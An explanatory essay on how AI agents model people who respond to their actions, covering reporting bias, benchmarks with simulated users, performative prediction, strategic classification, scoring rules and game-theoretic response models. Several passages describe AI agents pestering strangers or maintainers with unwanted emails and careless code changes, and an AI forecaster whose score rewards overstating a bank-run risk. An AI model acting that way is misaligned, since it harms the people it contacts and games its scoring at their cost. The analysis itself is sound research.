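Language models learn about people mostly from what people write, and writers leave a lot out. *Social World Models* cites research on reporting bias, the tendency of texts to mention striking events and skip what readers can fill in. Narratives often omit what each person believed or wanted. They are also usually told from the view of someone who knows everything, whereas a participant sees only part of the situation.

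A maintainer's public comments might therefore include "Closing this" but not mention the hour spent preparing the task for a beginner. A support log records that staff stopped replying but doesn't include the email from the lawyers that explains why. A model trained on such records has data on the action $b$ but little on what produced it.

This is probably only part of the explanation, because novels, advice columns and forum arguments discuss motives at length, and the AI Village agents evidently knew why unwanted thank-you emails annoy people. Their training may have given them little reason to use that knowledge before acting.

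### Practice without opposition

AI companies don't publish full lists of their training tasks, so it is hard to establish how often agents in training meet someone who can respond. Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare agents, offer indirect evidence. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* that benchmarks shape what developers train agents on as well as how they test them. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and compared them with American jobs. Only two of the benchmarks, with 3,900 tasks in total, fell into their "Social" category. Gathering information and working with computers dominated the collection, while interacting with others received minimal coverage.

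These figures group benchmarks by subject, not by whether they include a person or agent who responds, so a benchmark under another heading may include a simulated colleague. The list also leaves out tau-bench, the best-known test with simulated customers. The imbalance is still large. Wang and colleagues attribute the general pattern to convenience, since researchers favor tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. A program can verify in seconds that new code passes its tests, but it is much harder to score whether the code's maintainer will want to hear from the agent again.

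*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research organization METR, acknowledges the same gap in its own tests. None of its tasks involved interacting with other autonomous agents, very few penalized a single mistake, and most of the environments changed only when the agent acted on them. AI agents did worse on tasks that were "messier" in such respects, but their performance on those tasks improved about as fast as on less messy ones. Better models may therefore also handle responders better, but these tests can't establish that because they didn't include any.

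*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) also describes the environments of three widely used benchmarks as static: WebArena for websites, SWE-bench for code and OSWorld for general computer use. Benchmarks are starting to add simulated users. According to *PersonaCUABench* (2026), OSWorld 2.0 adds one whom the agent can question. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) also lists SWE-DIVE, which turns coding tasks into conversations with a simulated user who responds to the agent's changes, and Cowork-Gym, in which a simulated user observes the workspace.

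Tau-bench shows that a simulated person can add a lot to a benchmark and still leave a lot out. An agent plays a customer-service representative, and a language model plays the customer. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and an agent passes a task if the shop's or airline's database ends up in exactly the right state and the customer has received the required information. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) explains that a successor, tau²-bench, also lets the customer act on the environment it shares with the agent.

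Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 tasks again with 451 people in the customer's role and compared the results with those from 31 simulated customers. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also volunteered more information and made fewer accusations. When the researchers wrote a prompt to make one simulator more lifelike, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but it resembled people less overall.

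The people in the experiment were role-playing, with no flight or refund of their own at stake, so real customers may well be less patient than the results suggest. Tau-bench's scoring also misses much of what would frustrate them, because an agent can infuriate a customer and still get full marks if the database is correct. People judged 33% of the passing conversations to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of the failing ones to be successes.

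The simulated customer also wants the agent to succeed. Nobody in the test plays a competitor, a fraud team or a stranger who never asked to hear from the agent. Some researchers are now building less cooperative simulated users. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) mentions simulators that play insistent, emotionally manipulative or malicious users. These would give an agent practice with difficult people, but to learn that its own behavior can make people difficult, it would need simulated people who start out reasonable and remember how it treated them.

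### Would enough history solve the problem?

A single-agent model could in principle learn all of this without a separate response model. If $s$ includes the entire history of dealings between the agent and the supplier, what looked like a changing policy may be a fixed rule that maps histories to actions. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, describe other agents this way, as functions from what they have observed to how they will behave. For example, tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so its behavior seems to change constantly, but a model that includes that move in its state can predict it perfectly.

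The objection is right in principle, but such a model would need a great deal of data. Suppose in each round the buyer makes a low or a normal offer and the supplier accepts or refuses, which gives four possible outcomes. Before the tenth round there are $4^9 = 262{,}144$ possible histories. Estimating an acceptance rate to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 observations, so a model that treats every history separately would need about 26 million negotiations of ten rounds each. Even a model that covers only runs of nine low offers would need more than 50,000 negotiations, because there are $2^9 = 512$ patterns of acceptance and refusal. Both figures assume that all suppliers follow the same rule and that every history occurs equally often.

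Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain that Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, is proven to find the best policy if it tries every action in every situation infinitely often. An agent in a single continuing relationship can't meet that condition if each situation includes the complete history, because a complete history never occurs twice.

Practical models need far less data because they treat similar histories alike. If only the number of previous low offers matters, making ten offers to each of 100 suppliers gives a usable estimate for every round. But the modeler has to decide that the number of low offers matters and that their timing, their wording and the supplier's other customers don't. These are assumptions about how suppliers respond, so the modeler has reintroduced a response model, perhaps a crude one. Foerster and colleagues describe the same trade-off for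 an agent that takes the other agents' policies as an extra input, which makes its problem stable again but much larger.

More data also can't supply what the agent never observes. A supplier's response depends on its own history, and the agent sees only the part that involves the two of them. The supplier may have heard about the agent from another supplier, or read that buyers now use software to bid.

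Large language models are the closest match to what the objection describes, since their training text covers a vast number of disputes, negotiations and friendships. They can draw on how people treat pushy buyers without having annoyed 50,000 suppliers themselves. Until recently, though, almost all of that text was about people dealing with other people, who get tired and usually give up well before the fortieth message. Accounts of agents that keep going are now accumulating, but the people who deal with agents can read them too, which may change how they react.

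## Can a forecast be right when acting on it changes the outcome?

People react to forecasts as well as to actions. If a newspaper reports that a bank is about to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. A forecast can also be self-defeating, meaning that it prevents what it predicts. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, recalls the prophet Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh and was surprised when its people repented and the city survived.

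A prediction is called performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. The prediction doesn't have to be public. For example, an agent that expects a supplier to give in will keep asking, and the supplier will react to the repeated requests.

### How a public forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people's reactions to a forecast change the outcome. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two replies from 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the expected winner or the underdog. All three concluded that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for people's response and publish a number that still comes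 true.

Suppose the outcome lies between 0 and 1, like a candidate's share of the vote. If a pollster announces $\hat{y}$, the actual share will be $R(\hat{y})$, where $R$ describes how voters respond. To be right, the pollster must announce a fixed point of $R$, which is a number $y^*$ for which $R(y^*) = y^*$.

A graph of $R$, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1, shows why a correct forecast exists. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve starts at or above the diagonal on the left edge, because the outcome can't be less than 0, and ends at or below it on the right edge, because the outcome can't be more than 1. A curve with no breaks must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

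Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that a forecast of $\hat{y}$ produces a vote share of $0.8 - 0.4\hat{y}$. If the pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 56%. If the pollster announces 56%, the candidate gets 57.6%. If the pollster announces about 57.1%, the forecast comes true.

The argument requires $R$ to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites an objection that people's reactions are rarely continuous. For example, if everyone goes to a beach when the forecast chance of a crowd is below 50%, and nobody goes otherwise, every forecast from 0% to 100% is wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster uses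 only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg was more optimistic in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), where he maintained that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one version that would come true.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that a forecaster can get around such jumps by randomizing. At the beach, the forecaster could announce 49.9% on half the days and 50.1% on the others. Crowds would then appear on half the days, which matches the average forecast. But the beach would always be crowded after the lower forecast and never after the higher one. Perdomo's method guarantees accuracy only on checks chosen in advance, so a check that looks at the two forecasts separately could still expose the error.

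### Retraining until the forecast fits

Forecasters seldom know $R$. Companies usually deploy a predictive model, collect new data and retrain the model when its predictions go wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) shows when this process settles on a stable model. In one example, a bank charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The bank's original estimate of the risk is then too low because the bank acted on it.

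Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that results from using the model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss, or penalty for error, on a data point $z$, then the model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

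$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

An optimal point $\theta_{PO}$ has the lowest performative risk of all. A stable point $\theta_{PS}$ meets a different condition:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Once the company has used $\theta_{PS}$ and collected the resulting data, no other parameters fit those data better, so retraining returns the same model.

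Suppose a support office forecasts $\theta$ thousand requests a month and hires staff to match. Faster answers attract more requests, so the office receives an average of $10 + 0.5\theta$ thousand a month. It starts with a forecast of 0 and gets 10 thousand requests, then forecasts 10 thousand and gets 15 thousand, and so on. If the office published its forecasts and people stayed away when they expected long queues, the coefficient of $\theta$ would be negative.

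| Average outcome when the forecast is θ | Successive forecasts | Where retraining leads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5θ | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Toward 20 |
| 10 − 0.5θ | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Toward 6.67, from alternate sides |
| 10 + 1.2θ | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.68 | Upward without limit |

With a slope of 1.2, the only self-consistent forecast is −50, and retraining moves the forecast away from it. In a real office, something else would limit the growth, such as the number of people who have questions.

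Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, with a constant $\gamma$. As a function of $\theta$, it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $\gamma$, so each dataset has one clear best answer.
- The loss is smooth, with a constant $\beta$. Its slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the data or the parameters, so a small shift in the data exerts only a limited pull on the best answer.
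- The distribution has a sensitivity $\varepsilon$ below $\gamma/\beta$. Changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by the average distance that the data points would have to travel.

A one-unit change in the model therefore changes the next model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is below 1, the distance to the stable point is multiplied by at most that ratio each time. In the support office, with squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the ratio is $\varepsilon$, the size of the slope. The condition holds for a slope of 0.5 but not for 1.2.

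If any condition fails, retraining may never settle. One of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples uses a loss that is linear in $\theta$, so the best $\theta$ is always at one end of the permitted range. Retraining then jumps between the two ends forever, however weakly people respond.

### A stable model can be the worst one

In the support office, the stable forecast of 20 is also optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal forecasts can differ when a forecast affects how predictable the outcome is. In a version of their coin example, the chance of heads is 70% plus one-fifth of the amount by which the announced probability exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, and heads then comes up 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83.3% has a lower average squared error, although heads comes up only 76.7% of the time. The exaggeration adds some error, but it also makes the coin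 more predictable, which reduces the error by a larger amount.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal points lie close together when people respond weakly and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that this guarantee is often too loose to be useful, and gives a counterexample in which retraining reliably converges to the worst possible model.

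Their mathematics fits a firm that makes a messaging device. People will pay more for the device when more units are in circulation, so if the firm makes $\theta$ units, each sells for $0.75\theta$. Making them costs $\theta^2/2$, and the factory can make at most 10. Each month, the firm takes the latest price as fixed and calculates the most profitable quantity, which equals the price. If it starts with 8 units, the price is 6, so it makes 6, the price falls to 4.5, and it makes 4.5. Output and profit both shrink toward zero. If the firm had made 10 units every month, it would have earned $10 \times 7.5 - 50 = 25$ a month.

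Each of the firm's decisions was correct for the price in its records, but the firm never considered that the price depended on its own output. In Miller and colleagues' notation, the trap occurs when $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, here between 0.5 and 1.

Miller and colleagues recommend first estimating how the data change in response to the model, then choosing the model that performs best once that response is included. The firm could try two output levels, see that the price rises by 0.75 for each extra unit, and conclude that it should run the factory at full capacity. The method depends on choosing roughly the right form for the response. If demand levels off after 6 units, the firm will make errors if it extends a straight line fitted to smaller quantities.

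Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting the data as they are, from steering, or moving people toward behavior that gives a lower loss. Making more devices to create demand is steering. So is promoting whatever makes a video platform's users easier to predict, which could lower the loss without benefiting the users.

### When people change what the model sees

If a model predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home, a family that learns this might buy more books. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Research on strategic classification studies how people change the facts a model uses about them (their "features") to get a better decision.

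Strategic classification is usually a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The decision maker moves first by announcing a rule. After seeing it, each person weighs the value of a better decision against the difficulty of changing their features. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the leader's best rule in this game is the optimal point of performative prediction.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. A loan is worth 8 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 1 to acquire without making the applicant any more likely to repay. Everyone who starts between 52 and 60 will pay to reach 60. If the bank foresees this and raises the threshold to 68, only people who start above 60 will qualify. The bank is lending to the right people again, but an applicant who starts at 61 must now spend 7 to get a loan.

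Some of the changes people make to get a better score are real improvements. Podimata (2025), in the review *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, contrasts a student who switches schools to improve their class rank with one who studies harder. Opening more credit accounts may raise a borrower's score without making them more reliable, whereas a higher income may help them repay. A decision maker who treats every response as cheating will discourage studying as well as switching schools.

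Podimata notes that most of this research assumes people know the rule and give their best response to it, though they seldom know it fully. If an agent that screens job applications published no rule, applicants would still trade guesses about which phrases get them an interview. They would probably respond more slowly and in more varied ways than the theory predicts, and they might make useless changes based on rumors.

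### Scores that reward a false forecast

A proper scoring rule can often keep forecasters honest by awarding points so that they expect the highest score when they report what they believe. This works when the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines cases where it can.

In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance $p$ of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual chance is then

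$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run are self-consistent, because issuing any one of them makes the actual chance match the forecast. One common scoring rule, the quadratic score, gives a forecaster twice the probability assigned to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.82 on average, even though a run is far more likely after the second. A forecast of 100% raises the actual chance of a run to 94.6% and scores about 0.89 on average, the highest expected score available. The rule would therefore reward an AI for overstating the danger and helping to cause a run.

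Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where the highest-scoring forecast is not self-consistent. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, such cases are the norm. In their simulations of 948 randomly generated responses with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10, on a scale where certainty of one outcome is about 1.41 from certainty of another. The simulations used simple linear responses, so this figure is only a rough guide to the size of the problem elsewhere.

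For two outcomes, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one. But these rules penalize errors at some probabilities far more than at others, so they would be impractical for paying a human expert or training an AI. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

Another remedy is to adjust the forecast while treating the outcome probabilities as fixed, then measure those probabilities again and repeat until the forecast stops changing. The final forecast is self-consistent, meaning it matches the probabilities that result from publishing it, and the forecaster gains nothing by steering the outcome. In the bank example, the newspaper's forecast ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. Both final forecasts are self-consistent, but depositors would much prefer the first.

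### Slow responses and learned policies

The basic framework assumes that people have finished responding before anyone retrains the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, whereas borrowers may take years to work out a bank's rule. They describe models in which only some people respond in each period. Suppose a change will eventually raise an average from 10 to 20, and 10% of people respond each week. The average is 11 after one week and about 16.5 after ten. An agent that checks the results of a new approach after one week could miss nine tenths of the reaction.

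Other extensions involve several companies, such as banks, whose models affect the same population. Each bank's data then depend on what every bank does, so one bank's retraining can destabilize another's model. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that repeated retraining can stabilize or become chaotic, depending on the conditions.

Performative reinforcement learning applies these ideas to policies. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work from 2023 in which the probabilities of an action's outcomes depend on the policy in use, as when suppliers adapt to a buyer who always bids low. If the probabilities don't change too sharply as the policy changes, repeated retraining converges to a stable policy. This setting is closer to an agent's situation than a single forecast is. However, a stable policy, like a stable forecast, may be far from the best one.

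### Well calibrated and still wrong about its influence

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, and so on for every other probability. Suppose an agent predicts that maintainers will accept 5% of its code changes. Because it expects so little from each change, it writes them carelessly and sends hundreds, and the maintainers accept 5%. The forecast matches the agent's logs, so retraining on them doesn't change it. If the agent had asked the maintainers what they needed and sent three careful changes, they might have accepted two, but the logs contain no such attempt.

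Perdomo proved that calibrated forecasts can have the worst possible accuracy. If an event's chance always equals the announced forecast, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time. But the forecasts don't help anyone tell when it will happen, and their average squared error is 0.25, the highest any fixed forecast can have here. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have no error.

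Sometimes the goal is to prevent the predicted outcome rather than to keep the forecast's error low. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, a district that judged the model by its accuracy would count the students who graduated because of it as errors. An agent that foresees an angry reply should likewise change its message, even though the forecast will then look wrong in its logs.

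To learn how its actions affect outcomes, an agent needs records of what happens when it acts differently. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that data from a single model generally lack this variation, because the model always makes the same prediction in the same situation. The effect of the prediction is therefore mixed up with the effect of the situation, much as low offers were mixed up with surplus stock in the purchasing agent's logs. They describe a procedure that tries out a range of models, estimates how the data change in response to each, and picks the model that does best according to the estimate. A more cautious version guards against the worst response within some distance of the estimate.

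Each trial affects real people, though, which makes experiments expensive and sometimes unethical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a full $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ by deploying one model after another. Most experiments take a fixed dataset and add an invented response. An agent's developers can use them to confirm that retraining converges when $\varepsilon$ is small, but not to find out how large $\varepsilon$ is for a support desk or a team of volunteer maintainers.

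## How can an agent represent someone who will respond?

An agent that can't experiment on a support desk can still use a response model to predict what the people there will do. Game theorists and AI researchers have proposed many such models, from a fixed list of replies to models of people who try to predict the agent in turn.

### What a response model has to specify

The refund case shows what any such model must cover:

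- Who notices the action. The support staff read message 12, the fraud system registers only the chargeback, and the lawyers know nothing until someone tells them.
- What the responder believes about the agent. Staff who think a stranded traveler is writing will put up with more than staff who suspect a bot.
- What the responder can do, and what they want. A support worker may be able to pay, refuse, stay silent or call the lawyers, and may care more about clearing the queue than about $480.
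- How soon they act. The account freeze comes at once, but a contested chargeback can take months.
- What they remember. The tenth message reaches someone who has read the other nine.

Most of this list appears in what *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) calls an agent's type. A type consists of the agent's beliefs, its possible actions, what it can observe, how it thinks the world works, what it wants and how it weighs the future. Memory is part of the beliefs, because a belief updated after every observation sums up everything the agent has seen. Representing timing takes extra work, because every agent in the framework moves once per turn.

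Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that nobody can read or change another party's beliefs directly. An agent can change them only by changing something the other party observes. A stranger who receives an AI-written thank-you note therefore reacts to the message they see, and the sender's good intentions affect that reaction only if the stranger can recognize them.

### A fixed reply or the best one

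The simplest response model ignores the agent's action:

$$P(b \mid s, a) = P(b \mid s).$$

The agent's model of the other party might give every reply the same probability, or use the frequencies in past records. This is accurate for people who never notice the agent. Anyone else may reply differently to the fortieth message than to the first, but the model gives the same forecast for both.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a game to illustrate what a player loses by treating another player as background noise. A player must open one of two doors, and gains 10 if it hides a prize or loses 100 if it hides a tiger. Listening for a growl lowers the player's score by 1 and gives the right side 85% of the time. Whenever anyone opens a door, the tiger's position changes at random for the next turn. A player who assumes the other has a fixed chance of opening a door each turn can't put much trust in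 two growls from the left, because the tiger may have moved between them. A player who models the other can also listen for creaking doors, and if there were none, the two growls are good evidence that the tiger is on the left.

A best-response model does depend on the agent's action. It gives the responder a utility $U(b \mid a)$, a number for how much they like each option after the agent does $a$, and predicts the option with the highest:

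$$b^* = \arg\max_b U(b \mid a).$$

Some planners for self-driving cars predict other drivers this way. The model is typically overconfident. If answering a message is only slightly better for the recipient than complaining about it, the model predicts an answer with certainty, and a tiny error in the estimated utilities can make it predict a complaint with the same certainty.

### Allowing for mistakes

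Noisy best response makes better options likelier without making them certain:

$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, U(b \mid a))}{\sum_{b'} \exp(\lambda\, U(b' \mid a))}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how strongly the responder's choice depends on differences in utility. At $\lambda = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\lambda$ grows they approach the best response. The idea is that people make an error more often when it reduces their utility less, as Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) explain in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*.

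Suppose an agent is deciding whether to email a stranger. The recipient's utility is 0 for ignoring the message, 1 for answering it and 0.5 for complaining about it, and $\lambda$ is 2. Multiplying each utility by $\lambda$ and exponentiating gives $e^0 = 1$, $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives about a 9% chance that the recipient ignores the message, a 67% chance that they answer it and a 24% chance that they complain about it.

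Now suppose that an answer is worth 10 to the agent's operator, silence is worth nothing and a complaint costs 40. A planner that keeps only the likeliest reply expects an answer, values the email at 10 and sends it. A planner that keeps all three replies gets

$$0.67 \times 10 - 0.24 \times 40 \approx -3$$

and doesn't send it. With these probabilities, the email is worth sending only if a complaint costs less than about 27. Both planners have the same response model, but one of them throws away the part that matters.

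The decision also depends on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above about 2.8, the predicted chance of a complaint is low enough that the email is worth sending. Nobody can look up $\lambda$ for a particular stranger, and its value only has meaning relative to the scale of the utilities. If the agent's developers rescore the options from 0 to 100 and leave $\lambda$ at 2, the predicted chance of a complaint drops to almost zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown had to convert the payoffs in ten sets of experiments into cents before they could fit a single $\lambda$ to all of them.

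The formula's predictions also depend on how the modeler lists the options. If the modeler lists complaining to the company and complaining on social media as separate options, each with a utility of 0.5, the total predicted chance of a complaint rises from 24% to 39%. That may be right if each option tempts the recipient separately, but if the recipient just wants to complain somewhere, splitting the option in two shouldn't make a complaint more likely.

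### How many steps ahead people think

Both kinds of best response leave out how the responder predicts what the other side will do. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) assumes that people reason in steps and that most soon stop. Its main example is a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins.

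Step-0 players don't think about the others and pick at random, so they average 50. Step-1 players expect everyone else to do that, and guess two thirds of 50, or about 33. Step-2 players expect a mixture of both, and so on. The model describes the share of people who take $k$ steps with a Poisson distribution,

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a good general guess. Step-2 players then believe that 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% at step 1. They expect an average of 40 and guess about 27. In experiments, the group average usually falls between 20 and 35. A player who reasoned all the way down would pick 0, and would usually lose to people who had thought less.

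The average number of steps varies with the players and the size of the prize. Camerer and colleagues estimated it at about 1 for a group of chief executives and 3.7 for game theorists, and it roughly doubled in one version of the game when the prize rose from $1 to $4 a round. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted the same model to 13,863 choices in 142 other games and got only 0.70 to 0.76. Part of the difference may arise because the model counts every careless mistake as a step-0 choice. But even when Wright and Leyton-Brown modeled mistakes separately, they estimated that about a third of players hadn't thought strategically at all.

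In the refund case, a support worker who reasons one step ahead assumes that the customer writes without considering the staff. One who reasons two steps ahead may suspect that the customer keeps writing because worn-down staff tend to pay, and refuse the refund for that reason. An agent that expects only one-step reasoning from staff will not predict this refusal.

The model's weak point is its assumption about step-0 behavior, which, as *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) points out, also drives the predictions for everyone above step 0. Random choice is a reasonable assumption for guessing numbers but a poor one for email, where it predicts that people who aren't thinking will complain a third of the time, when they mostly ignore the message. The players in the model also never consider that someone else may have thought as far as they have, so an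 agent that reasons like them will underestimate others who reason as far as it does.

### Equilibrium, and how well it predicts people

In a Nash equilibrium, every party's policy is a best response to all the others. If $\pi_i$ is one party's policy and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's, then for every party

$$\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi} U_i(\pi, \pi_{-i}).$$

In an equilibrium, everyone's expectations are correct, so nobody regrets their choice. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi name two drawbacks for an agent that has to act. There may be several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium doesn't tell the agent what to do if the others aren't following it.

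Both problems could arise between a coding agent and a maintainer. Careful work is worthwhile only if the maintainer reads it, and reading is worthwhile only if the work is careful. It can therefore be an equilibrium for the agent to make careful changes and the maintainer to read them carefully, but also for the agent to make careless changes and the maintainer to delete them unread. An agent that assumes the first equilibrium will waste effort on careful changes if the maintainer is used to the second and deletes them unread.

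People also often don't play equilibrium strategies, at least the first time they play a game. In 82% of the games that Wright and Leyton-Brown collected, people made choices that have zero probability in every Nash equilibrium. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested the main theories on 93,460 decisions in 2,416 simple two-player games. It scored each theory on a scale from 0% (random guessing) to 100% (a neural network trained on the decisions). Nash equilibrium scored 22%, while a model with one step of reasoning, noise and risk aversion scored 82%.

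Most of the rest came from letting the parameters vary from game to game, which brought the best model to 97%. People's choices were noisier in games that were harder to work out. A planner with one fixed $\lambda$ will therefore be overconfident in its predictions when the responder faces a complicated decision.

Better forecasts of people can also lead to better choices. Camerer and colleagues calculated what a player would have earned in five sets of experiments by choosing the best response to each theory's forecasts. They measured the improvement over what players actually earned as a share of the possible gain, which is the improvement available to someone who knew the others' choices in advance. Using the step model's forecasts would have achieved between 17% and 71% of the possible gain. Using Nash equilibrium would have achieved at most 39%, and in one set it would have earned slightly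 less than the players did.

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) combines equilibrium with noise, so that every player makes mistakes and takes the others' mistakes into account. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that without further restrictions this model can fit any behavior in any game that can be written as a table of choices and payoffs, so a good fit to past behavior is not evidence for the unrestricted model.

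Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who made a single choice at the same time as an opponent and could see the payoffs. A support worker reads the agent's message before replying and remembers the previous one, and the agent isn't told the worker's payoffs. The experiments are good reason to include noise and limited reasoning in a response model, but the model's parameter values for a support desk can't be taken from them.

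### Modeling someone who is modeling the agent

An agent is often unsure which model fits the person it is dealing with. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework, the interactive POMDP, lets it consider several at once. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to plan when the agent can't see the full state of the world and has to assign probabilities to the possibilities. The interactive version adds the other party to what the agent is unsure about:

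$$IS_i = S \times M_j.$$

Here $S$ is the set of possible physical states, and $M_j$ is the set of possible models of the other party, $j$. A model can be as simple as a fixed reply or as detailed as a full type, which includes $j$'s beliefs and aims.

In the email example, suppose the agent gives an 80% chance that the recipient is receptive, with the utilities used earlier. Otherwise the recipient is weary, with a utility of 1 for ignoring messages, 0 for answering and 0.5 for complaining. At $\lambda = 2$, a receptive person ignores a message 9% of the time and a weary one 67% of the time. If the first email gets no answer, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the recipient is weary:

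$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.67}{0.2 \times 0.67 + 0.8 \times 0.09} \approx 65\%.$$

The chance of an answer to a second email is then about 29%, compared with 55% for the first. A single-agent model with a fixed answer rate would not predict the drop.

This calculation still assumes that the recipient stays the same. In a full interactive POMDP, the agent also works out what the recipient has observed and how that changes their beliefs. For example, a second email may convince them that the sender is a bot. To predict this, the agent needs to model what the recipient believes about the agent, which may include the recipient's guess about what the agent thinks of them, and so on without end.

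Equilibrium avoids the regress with a fixed point, like the self-consistent public forecasts of Grunberg and Modigliani. Everyone's beliefs match everyone's behavior, so reasoning one level further changes nothing. The step model and the practical version of the interactive POMDP stop at a chosen depth, and the lowest-level party treats everyone else as noise. An agent that stops at any depth may fail to predict an opponent who goes deeper. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain that no agent can escape this entirely, because a perfect one would have to model the other party's model of itself, which leads to an impossibility result much like Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

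Adding levels also takes much more computation. If the agent considers up to $M$ models at each of $l$ levels, it has to solve on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs. That is about a thousand for ten models and three levels, and even one can be very hard to solve. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the work by tracking a random sample of the possible beliefs instead of all of them, but this doesn't reduce the number of plans to compare. Most people seem to take only a step or two of this kind of reasoning, so two or three levels may be enough for dealing with them, but another software agent could go further.

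### Different aims, same behavior

All of these models except the fixed reply require information about what the responder wants, which an agent usually has to infer from what the responder does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behavior alone isn't enough to determine this. They treat a person's policy $\pi$ as the result of a way of reasoning, $p$, applied to that person's aims, $R$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy and any aims, some way of reasoning produces that policy from those aims, because $p$ can ignore the aims and always produce $\pi$.

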